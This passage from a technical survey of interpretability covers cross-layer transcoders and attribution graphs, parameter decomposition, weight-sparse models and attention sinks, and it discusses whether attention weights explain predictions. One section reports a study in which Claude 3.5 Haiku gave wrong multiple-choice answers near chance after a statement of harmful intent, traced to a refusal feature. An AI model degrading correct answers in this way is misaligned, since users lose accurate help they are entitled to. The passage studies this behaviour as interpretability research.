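A replacement model is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of its MLP layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest predictions by keeping only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 Small and reported 59% token accuracy in *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*.

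### Attribution graphs

A replacement model whose predictions differ from the original's half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it for each prompt. They freeze the normalisation scales and, as in path expansion, the attention patterns. At every layer and position, they also add an error term equal to the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's. The corrected replacement has exactly the same activations and logits as the original on that prompt. The error terms guarantee this match however bad the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence for the explanation.

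With attention and normalisation fixed, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold in each feature. The input to a feature $t$ is then a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes $s$:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and through the OV circuits of the frozen heads. For example, suppose a "Dallas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "Texas" feature, so it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the "Texas" feature's input. If a token's embedding contributes 0.8 and an error term contributes −0.3, the total input is 2.5.

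An attribution graph draws these contributions, for a single prompt, as arrows between the tokens, active features, error terms and output logits. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) says the main reason for working prompt by prompt was to avoid interference weights, which are connections that superposition creates between unrelated features.

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning removes about nine in ten nodes, after which the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

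Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. On the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to favour "Austin". It also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" that bypasses "Texas".

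Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Two causes of failure follow directly from the construction:

- Fixed attention patterns show what a head moved but not why it attended there. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph says that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier. It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which researchers had already explained in two-layer models. (Later work adds feature-level accounts of attention scores.)
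- Error terms have no inputs and no interpretation. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

The learned parts can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features became more specific as the transcoder grew. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, one general step in the model may appear as a different set of features on each prompt.

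### Does the graph describe the model or its substitute?

The main objection to this approach is that a transcoder, which learns to give the same outputs as the MLP layers, may compute them by a different method. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this could happen even if the transcoder had zero error on the training data.

The cross-layer design makes it easy to leave out steps that the model takes. Suppose a model's first MLP layer computes "A and B" and its second combines the result with C. A single cross-layer feature can compute $\text{ReLU}(A + B + C - 2)$ in the first layer and write the answer straight into the second layer's output. The answer is right for every combination of zeros and ones, but the graph has one step where the model has two. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this error in a small model of Boolean logic whose true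 circuit was known. The transcoders replaced deep circuits with sums of shallow ones and still matched the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case in a language model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, which are trained one layer at a time, showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other over many layers. The cross-layer graph was much shorter and did not show this interaction.

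Goodfire compared a graph with a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out. When GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain neurons favour numbers above the last two digits of the starting year, and they do this for any starting year. The transcoder's most influential feature favoured large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote "62" after "1790". Other features worked only for a narrow range of years. Goodfire had selected the features from the 1711 prompt alone, which may explain some of the difference.

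A note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, gives a partial reply. A transcoder has to match the model after every layer, with only one nonlinearity in between. Similarly, if two sorting programs had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably have to be the same program. But the note also constructs examples in which a transcoder's mechanism differs from the model's.

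The stronger reply is to treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it on the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Dallas" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the "Texas" features weakened, while the features for naming a capital barely changed. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

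Such tests support the outline of a graph better than its details. The experimenters changed whole groups of features, and they usually tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Their procedure also holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so some effects on other features agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

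Ameisen and colleagues also tested the predictions more generally. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. When they made the same change in the original model and the corrected replacement, the results one layer later pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8). The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, and larger transcoders did slightly worse.

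### Splitting the weights themselves

Another response is to do without a substitute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, present a method from Goodfire called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It writes each of the model's own weight matrices as a sum:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each term $u_c v_c^\top$ is a subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the input with $v_c$ and outputs $u_c$ scaled by the result. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. $\Delta$ is the remainder, and training keeps it small.

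There are endless ways to split a matrix like this, so the method needs a test for good ones. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these numbers down. It also requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when each matrix becomes

$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A subcomponent with $g_c = 0$ is unimportant and can be fully on, fully off or anywhere in between. The remainder always counts as unimportant. The output should stay about the same under every combination of these settings. There are too many combinations to try, so training uses random settings and an adversarial search for the ones that harm the output most.

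The test is so strict because a weaker one would accept parts that reveal nothing about the model. For each training text, we could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output on that text and counts as important only there. This collection would reproduce all the training outputs. It would pass if we always switched off all the unimportant parts together, but it would fail once we switched some of them back on, because they interfere.

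Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents across 24 matrices, but only 9,972 were ever noticeably important, and an average of 205 were needed per token. Allowing more subcomponents didn't increase the number used, whereas the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the number allowed. This suggests that VPD avoids feature splitting.

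VPD also applies to attention, where its parts usually extend over several heads, and the results are direct evidence that a head can be the wrong unit of explanation. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together make heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent positions. Removing the pair's contribution to the attention scores did the same in every head that had attended to those positions, including the one researchers would normally label the "previous-token head".

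Bushnaq and colleagues tested the role of one subcomponent by editing it. This subcomponent is important at the eyes of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and they changed its $u_c$ so that it wrote the direction for "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They admit that they picked a favourable example. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

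The decomposition is far from complete. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the subcomponents on and the remainder removed it was 2.72, but with only the important ones it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original had reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training. The adversarial test also gives poor results when the search runs for longer:

| Steps of adversarial search | Difference from the original's predictions (KL divergence) |
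|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness to such removals is desirable, since a thorough enough search can exploit random noise in parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

The choice of test strongly affects how simple an explanation looks. For the prompt "< u , v", the model predicts ">". If everything outside the circuit is set to its estimated importance, 14 subcomponents are enough to produce this prediction. Those 14 fail completely under the adversarial test, and a graph that passes it for the shorter prompt "< u" has 162 subcomponents. The researchers say in a post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that this casts some doubt on small circuits found by other methods.

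The evidence for the method so far comes from a small model, and identifying which parts matter requires a second trained network. The method's graphs show how strongly one part influences another but don't give the function that connects them, so one can't compute the model's output from a graph alone.

### Training models with few connections

It may be easier to train an understandable model than to explain an ordinary one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) took this approach at OpenAI, training GPT-2-style models on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and it is harder for a feature to become spread over many neurons during training.

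They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every neuron and channel outside it was frozen at its average value. (A channel is one entry of the stream or of a head's query, key or value vectors.) These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely harmed performance on that task.

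The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key, so the final position attends to the opening mark.
3. The head uses the second neuron's output as its value, which tells the final position which mark to write.

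The evidence for another circuit is more striking, because the circuit's mechanism predicted a mistake. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, a head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but among 100 tokens they average only 0.02. The model should therefore close a nested list with one bracket instead of two if the list is long enough, and it does. Ordinary models of similar ability make the same mistake.

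Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and they don't expect the method to reach the most capable models. They studied three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each still took about a day of work to understand. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a 2026 follow-up, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models.

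An explanation of a sparse model describes the model itself rather than a substitute, which avoids the objection to transcoders but leaves existing models unexplained. Gao and colleagues tried to connect sparse models to existing ones by training a sparse model next to an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar experiment with colons had a weaker effect. But a bridged model is still a substitute for the ordinary one, so an explanation of it needs the same tests as an attribution graph.

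### Are neurons really the wrong units?

All these methods assume that a circuit of neurons would be too large or too confusing to use. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, dispute that it would be too large. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verbs such as "is" and "are" after a singular or plural subject. Keeping about 200 MLP neurons and replacing all the others with their average activations reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

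Earlier comparisons used the MLP layer's output, after $W_{\text{out}}$ has mixed the neurons together, which partly explains why they favoured learned features. Measuring the neurons before that step made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method for estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with learned features. Neurons also need no extra training and leave no error terms, because they are already parts of the model.

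Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment with Llama's neurons. They found small groups of neurons that connect a city with its state, and changing those neurons' activations changed the capital that the model named.

These results are compatible with superposition, because two hundred neurons can be enough for one task even if each responds to unrelated things in other texts, like the neuron for French and years. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features easier to interpret than neurons, even when they ignored weak neuron activations. Several sets of parts may also pass the same test. But anyone who now proposes to replace a model's neurons has to show that the new parts are easier to understand, since a smaller circuit is no longer enough.

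## Do attention weights show what a model uses?

Attention weights are easier to obtain than features or circuits because every forward pass produces them, and they are easy to display as a heatmap over the text. In the 2010s, many researchers treated the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that assumption and mostly rejected it.

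### The 2019 dispute

Jain and Wallace studied models other than transformers, most of which used a bidirectional LSTM. This recurrent network reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word. One attention layer gave each vector a weight, and a final layer made the prediction from the weighted average. The tasks included judging film reviews, finding diagnoses in hospital notes and answering questions about news stories.

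If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters. Two such measures are how much the output changes when the word is deleted and the gradient, which is the output's sensitivity to a small change in the word's input. Jain and Wallace ranked words by attention weight and by each of these measures, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between weights and gradients and about 0.30 between weights and deletion. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, both averages were around 0.1.

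If attention weights show what a model uses, different weights should also lead to different predictions. Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the trained model fixed and searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01. They often succeeded. In one negative film review, the original weights favoured "waste" and the alternative weights favoured "was", yet the output was 0.01 both times. The main exception was the notes of patients with diabetes. A few words in those notes almost determine the diagnosis, and moving weight away from them changed the prediction.

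Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with other measures but not their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had made up new weights for each text separately, and no trained model had produced them. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so many weightings will lead to the same number. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

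Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on the same kind of model:

- They replaced the learned weights with equal ones. On two news tasks this made almost no difference, so those tasks can't settle the dispute, because the model doesn't need attention for them.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points. For notes without diabetes, the weights already varied a lot by chance, which makes the alternative weights there less impressive.
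- They trained a complete second model to make the same predictions with different weights. On film reviews, this adversary scored as well as the original, although its weights had an average divergence of 0.615 from the original's, where the maximum is 0.693.
- They gave each set of weights to a simpler network that sees every word without its context.

The last test produced these F1 scores, where 1 is perfect:

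| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM model's attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task. That doesn't show that the model's own predictions depended on those weights, and the adversary's success suggests that they often didn't have to. Wiegreffe and Pinter conceded that such adversaries should worry anyone who wants one faithful explanation from attention weights.

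These results come from LSTM models and apply to transformers only by extension. In the LSTM models, everything that reached the final layer had passed through one set of attention weights. A transformer has many heads in many layers, and the residual stream carries information past all of them. One reason Jain and Wallace suggested for the weak correlations is that the LSTM mixes the whole text into each word's vector before attention weights the vectors. With an encoder that treated each word separately, the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. This reason also applies to transformers, because they mix positions from the first layer onwards.

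### Why a large weight can have little effect

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides had argued mainly from experiments. For a transformer, the equations already show what the weight leaves out, since position $j$ adds $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to the stream at position $i$. Suppose that the first entry of the stream raises the logit of one particular token, and that the second entry raises every logit equally:

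| Position | Weight | $W_{OV}\, x_j$ | Contribution | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | (0.1, 0) | (0.07, 0) | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.20 | (0, 3) | (0, 0.60) | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.10 | (4, 0) | (0.40, 0) | 0.40 |

Position 1 gets most of the weight but adds almost nothing, because its vector is short. Position 2 adds the longest vector, but this raises all logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it matters only if a later layer uses the second entry. Position 3 has the smallest weight but the largest effect on the prediction, though a later layer could cancel that effect by subtracting 0.40 from the first entry.

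Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length in the last column instead of the weight alone. They tested this on BERT, an encoder from 2018, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT's heads put very large weights on the marker that separates two passages. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors from this marker tended to be short where the weights were large (rank correlation −0.69), so the marker contributed little. In one head, vector lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66 across tokens, so a token with a tenth of another's weight could still contribute more.

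BERT also seems to use these lengths to give common words less influence. The more frequent a word was, the shorter its vector tended to be, but frequency was almost unrelated to the weights. In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths also matched words with their translations more accurately than the weights did. But length ignores direction, so ranking by length would put position 2 in the table first.

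Cancellation by later layers also happens in real models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that an early MLP layer of Llama 2 7B writes very large numbers into a few entries of the stream at a few tokens. These numbers dominate the stream through most of the model, until a layer near the end adds nearly the same numbers with the opposite sign. They come from MLP layers rather than attention heads, but they show that even very large values in the middle of a model can be gone before the logits are computed.

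### Different patterns with the same output

Some changes to an attention pattern have no effect on the rest of the model. Suppose a head of size 1 has the values 1, 2 and 3 at three positions. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) both give a weighted average of 2, so everything the model computes from the head's output is the same in both cases.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that this is the normal case for long texts. Let $T$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the vectors $W_{OV}\, x_j$. A head of size $d_h$ can only produce vectors in a space of $d_h$ dimensions, so $T$ has rank at most $d_h$. We want a change $\delta$ to the weights that satisfies

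$$\delta^\top T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

The first condition keeps the output the same, and the second keeps the sum of the weights at one. Together they impose at most $d_h + 1$ constraints on $n$ numbers, so a nonzero solution exists whenever $n > d_h + 1$. The new weights must also be positive, which holds for small enough $\delta$ because softmax weights are always above zero. In the example, $\delta$ is a multiple of $(1, -2, 1)$. For a head of size 128 and a text of 2,048 tokens, there are at least 1,919 independent directions in which the final position's weights can change without changing the output.

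Brunner and colleagues therefore split each attention pattern into a part that affects the output and a part that doesn't, and called the first part effective attention. In BERT, effective attention resembled the raw weights less and less as texts grew beyond 64 tokens, the size of its heads. Effective attention also lacked the raw weights' peak on the separator marker in the middle layers, which agrees with what Kobayashi and colleagues found by measuring vector lengths.

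The theorem implies that two heatmaps can differ even when the head did the same thing. The actual weights are still certain, since anyone can read them from the forward pass. The theorem also counts patterns that the head might never produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) adds the requirement that the head's own queries and keys can produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had already raised a similar objection to weights that no trained model had produced.

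### Attention sinks

In many language models, the first token receives the most attention. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that it receives 52% of all attention in GPT-2 Medium, whatever the text is about. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that 46% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, compared with 78% in the 405-billion-parameter model.

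The first token can attend only to itself, so the first attention layer copies its value without mixing in others. This makes the token easy for a model to recognise, and *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this layer separates first tokens from all others. A small set of neurons then makes the first token's vector very long. When one word is repeated many times in a row, the average of the values is also close to that word's own value, and such words attract about as much attention as a first token does.

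Sun and colleagues explain that normalisation turns these very long vectors into nearly the same vector in every text, so heads can learn queries that match it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token's value vector, by contrast, is unusually short. A head that attends to that token therefore outputs almost nothing.

This solves the problem with "The creature slept", where a head that looks for adjectives has to put its weight somewhere even though there are none. Barbero and colleagues give an example from Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start of the text. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start marker has the shortest, so the head has much effect only when the previous token is an apostrophe.

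They also argue that sinks stop deep models from mixing tokens until their vectors become too similar. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B without the start marker than with it. Small models they trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts developed strong ones.

The best evidence that sinks let heads write nothing comes from giving heads another way to do so. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate to each head. If $r_i$ is the head's weighted average of values and $u_i$ is the normalised stream at the current position, the gated result is

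$$r_i' = r_i \odot \sigma(W_g u_i)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each entry into a number between 0 and 1, so the head can switch its output off. Qiu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba, trained models with 15 billion parameters and compared several versions of the gate:

| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| On the head's output, separate for each head | 4.8% |
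| On the head's output, shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| On each value, computed from the attended token | 29.7% |
| On the head's output, the same for every input | 36.4% |
| On the head's output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% |

The sink nearly disappears only if a gate computed from the current token can bring each head's output close to zero. A gate that can only halve the output (last row) leaves the sink almost as strong as before. The gate on values removed most of the very large activations but not the sink, so the sink can persist without most of them.

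Another solution is to add a constant to the denominator of the softmax, as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss does:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\exp(b) + \sum_{r \le i} \exp(s_{ir})}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the attention score and $b$ is a learned number for each head. If a head gives four tokens a score of 0 each, the ordinary softmax gives each a weight of 0.25. With $b = 4$, each gets 0.017, and 93% of the attention goes to no token. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, tested this constant and several gates in models of up to 350 million parameters. A gate computed from each value alone left the sink in place, as it did for Qiu and colleagues. Wang argues that such gates help by partly letting a head write nothing and by filtering out irrelevant content in the values. In the smallest models (10 million parameters), almost all of the benefit came from writing nothing, but at 350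 million parameters filtering contributed about as much.

These remedies don't always remove the sink. According to *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026), the first token can still get substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4, even though the model has a learned sink parameter. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence for gating covers only texts of up to 128,000 tokens, well below what some newer models accept.

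Zhang, Khan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks* that, besides switching heads off, a sink adds a shared "tag" to the tokens that attend to it, which later layers can use. The gating results don't exclude this, since even a short value vector is a signal if many tokens receive it. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, a mathematical account from November 2026, describes a sink as a few dominant directions in the covariance between tokens, which the gate shrinks. On all these accounts, a large weight on the first token in a heatmap is poor evidence that the model is using that token's meaning.

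### Why a head attends where it does

Value vectors help to show what a weight does, but not why it is large. The attribution graphs described earlier had this gap, because they held attention patterns fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of it by splitting the attention score itself. They used sparse autoencoders to write each stream vector as a sum of feature directions plus an error. If feature $f$ has activation $a_f$ at the query position and feature $g$ has activation $b_g$ at the key position, the score becomes

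$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_f \sum_g a_f\, b_g\, \big(d_f^\top W_{QK}\, d_g\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

where $d_f$ and $d_g$ are the features' directions. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score.

For the prompt about Aunt Sally, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. A previous-token head had supplied the information that "Sally" follows "Aunt". Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys of the relevant heads without changing what those heads would copy. Claude 3.5 Haiku then predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

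In another case, the model correctly answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both prompts, heads attend from the colour to "banana", but one group of heads does so when the colour fits the object and a different group does so when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries moved attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer to "No". A heatmap averaged over all heads could look much the same for both questions.

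The method explains attention scores but not the weights computed from them. A position can get a small weight because another position has a higher score, and researchers still have to look for such competition by hand. The error terms also remain unexplained, and rotary position embeddings have an effect that the features don't capture. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for small subspaces in which queries and keys match. In large language models, it finds subspaces that encode categories of meaning and others that encode which items in a text belong together.

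### Wrong answers under harmful intent

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (November 2025) described a behaviour that depends directly on where heads attend. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 multiple-choice questions with two options each, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The model still seemed to represent which option was right, since a "correct answer" feature was more active on the correct option in about 93% of cases. Normally, certain heads attend to the option with this feature and copy its letter. Under harmful intent, these heads gave the two options similar attention and often slightly favoured the wrong one. The mistake therefore arose in the attention step, not in a later layer that reversed a correct choice.

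The researchers traced the change to a feature that is active when the model refuses a request and offers an alternative. In the queries of these heads, it interacts negatively with features for harmful content in the keys. Invented numbers show how this could confuse the heads, if harmful-content features are more active on the correct option:

| Option | Score from "correct answer" | Score from refusal and harm | Total | Weight |
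|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.0 | −2.6 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.55 |

Without the refusal column, the correct option would get a weight of 0.90. The corresponding experiment was to steer the refusal feature negatively, by subtracting its direction from the model's activations, and this raised accuracy to 93%. Changing only the queries of some heads in the middle layers had the same effect, which is good evidence that the feature works through attention.

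An accuracy of 48.1% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. If the model reliably identified the correct option to avoid it, accuracy should be near zero, so the result fits confused attention better than a deliberate choice of the wrong answer. This explanation is incomplete, because weakening the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore the right answer, although strengthening it on the wrong option raised accuracy to 81%. The work covers one model and one kind of question, and Anthropic asks readers to treat it like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

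Attention patterns may be less informative about other refusals. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) studied vectors that make models refuse or comply and found that they act mainly through the OV circuit. Much of their effect is therefore on what heads write, which a heatmap doesn't show.

### When a pattern is informative

Small weights support firmer conclusions than large ones. The length of a position's contribution through a head is its weight times the length of $W_{OV}\, x_j$, so if that vector has an ordinary length, a weight near zero means the position contributed almost nothing through that head. Its information could still have arrived through another head, or through another position that had already received it.

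A large attention weight is informative when we also know what the head writes and whether this changes the answer. In the multiple-choice study, researchers knew that the heads copy the letter of the option they attend to, and shifting the heads' attention changed the answer. For an unfamiliar head, we would compute $A_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ and see which logits or later components it affects, then change the attention weights and run the rest of the model to see whether the answer changes. We need the feature-level terms only to explain why the head attended there.

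A small effect from changing a single head doesn't prove that its attention pattern was irrelevant. In the "Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3% and 10% of all heads, probably because later heads began to attend when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes to produce the same effect.

If the question is only which input words influenced an answer, attention may be the wrong thing to measure. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers worry about the faithfulness of attention when other methods measure the importance of inputs directly. But the results of those methods need interpreting too. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the start marker always in first place, and when they removed the marker, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. By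 that measure the marker is extremely important, although it mostly lets heads write nothing.

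## Can behaviour be read directly from the weights?

A description read from a model's trained weights should hold for every input, whereas an attention pattern describes only one. Elhage and colleagues thought they had such a description for one-layer models without MLP layers. Once the matrices are multiplied out, they wrote, "we can simply read off skip-trigrams" from the QK and OV tables. A post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, showed that these models are not equivalent to lists of skip-trigrams, although some readers had taken the paper to mean that they were.

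### Four strings

The counterexample is a language with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. A model must predict the fourth letter from the first three. No single earlier letter helps, because T and F each follow it half the time.

In a list of skip-trigrams with Q as the present token, each earlier token adds a fixed amount to each logit. Let $s_A$ be what A adds to the logit of T minus what it adds to the logit of F, and likewise for B, C and D. Let $c$ be the contribution of Q itself. Getting all four strings right requires

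$$\begin{aligned} s_A + s_C + c &> 0 \quad \text{(ACQT)} \\ s_A + s_D + c &< 0 \quad \text{(ADQF)} \\ s_B + s_C + c &< 0 \quad \text{(BCQF)} \\ s_B + s_D + c &> 0 \quad \text{(BDQT)} \end{aligned}$$

Adding the first and fourth conditions gives $s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D + 2c > 0$. Adding the second and third gives $s_A + s_B + s_C + s_D + 2c < 0$, so no choice of scores satisfies all four conditions. Letting the scores depend on position doesn't help, because A and B always come first and C and D always come second. If the four strings are equally common, even the best scores give no lower average loss than guessing between T and F.

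A one-layer transformer with two heads can solve the problem. This version uses smaller numbers than the post, which has scores of 100,000:

| Attended token | Score in head 1 | Head 1 adds | Score in head 2 | Head 2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | nothing | 10 | nothing |
| B | 10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |
| C | 0 | 4 to T | 0 | 4 to F |
| D | 0 | 4 to F | 0 | 4 to T |
| Q | −10 | nothing | −10 | nothing |

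For ACQ, the exponentials in head 1 are 0.00005, 1 and 0.00005, so C gets a weight of 0.9999 and the head adds almost exactly 4 to T. In head 2, the exponential for A is about 22,026, so nearly all the weight goes to A and the head writes almost nothing. T ends up 4 ahead of F, which gives T a probability of 0.98. For BCQ, head 1 attends to B and writes nothing, while head 2 attends to C and adds 4 to F. The two strings with D work the same way, with T and F exchanged.

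This is possible because the softmax divides each token's exponential by the total, so a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores. In head 1, C has a score of 0 whether the text begins with A or B, but C's weight falls from 0.9999 to 0.00005 when B replaces A, because B's exponential makes the denominator much larger. Without the division, each token would again add a fixed amount, and the proof above would rule out the solution.

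Longer rules with two earlier tokens would cover these four strings. But according to the post, for rules of any fixed length, some one-layer transformer computes a function that no sum of such rules can match.

The path expansion is still correct, because its equation includes the attention pattern with its softmax. Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that this pattern depends on all the earlier tokens. The mistake is to treat the entries of the tables as separate rules that can be added up.

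Training can find solutions of this kind. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a one-layer model with two heads that must give a different answer for each unordered pair of numbers from 1 to 4 in a text. One head learned to attend to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The other learned the reverse order. Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to the 3, which means there is no 2, so it raises the answers for 3 paired with 1, 3 or 4. The second head attends to the 4, which means there is no 1, so it raises the answers for 4 paired with 2, 3 or 4. The answer for 3 and 4 is the only one that both heads raise.

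The task was chosen because it needs such interactions, so we can't infer from the result how common they are in language models. The Alignment Forum post mentions an informal check of this, in which bigrams and skip-trigrams described a model only moderately well.

### Competing proteins

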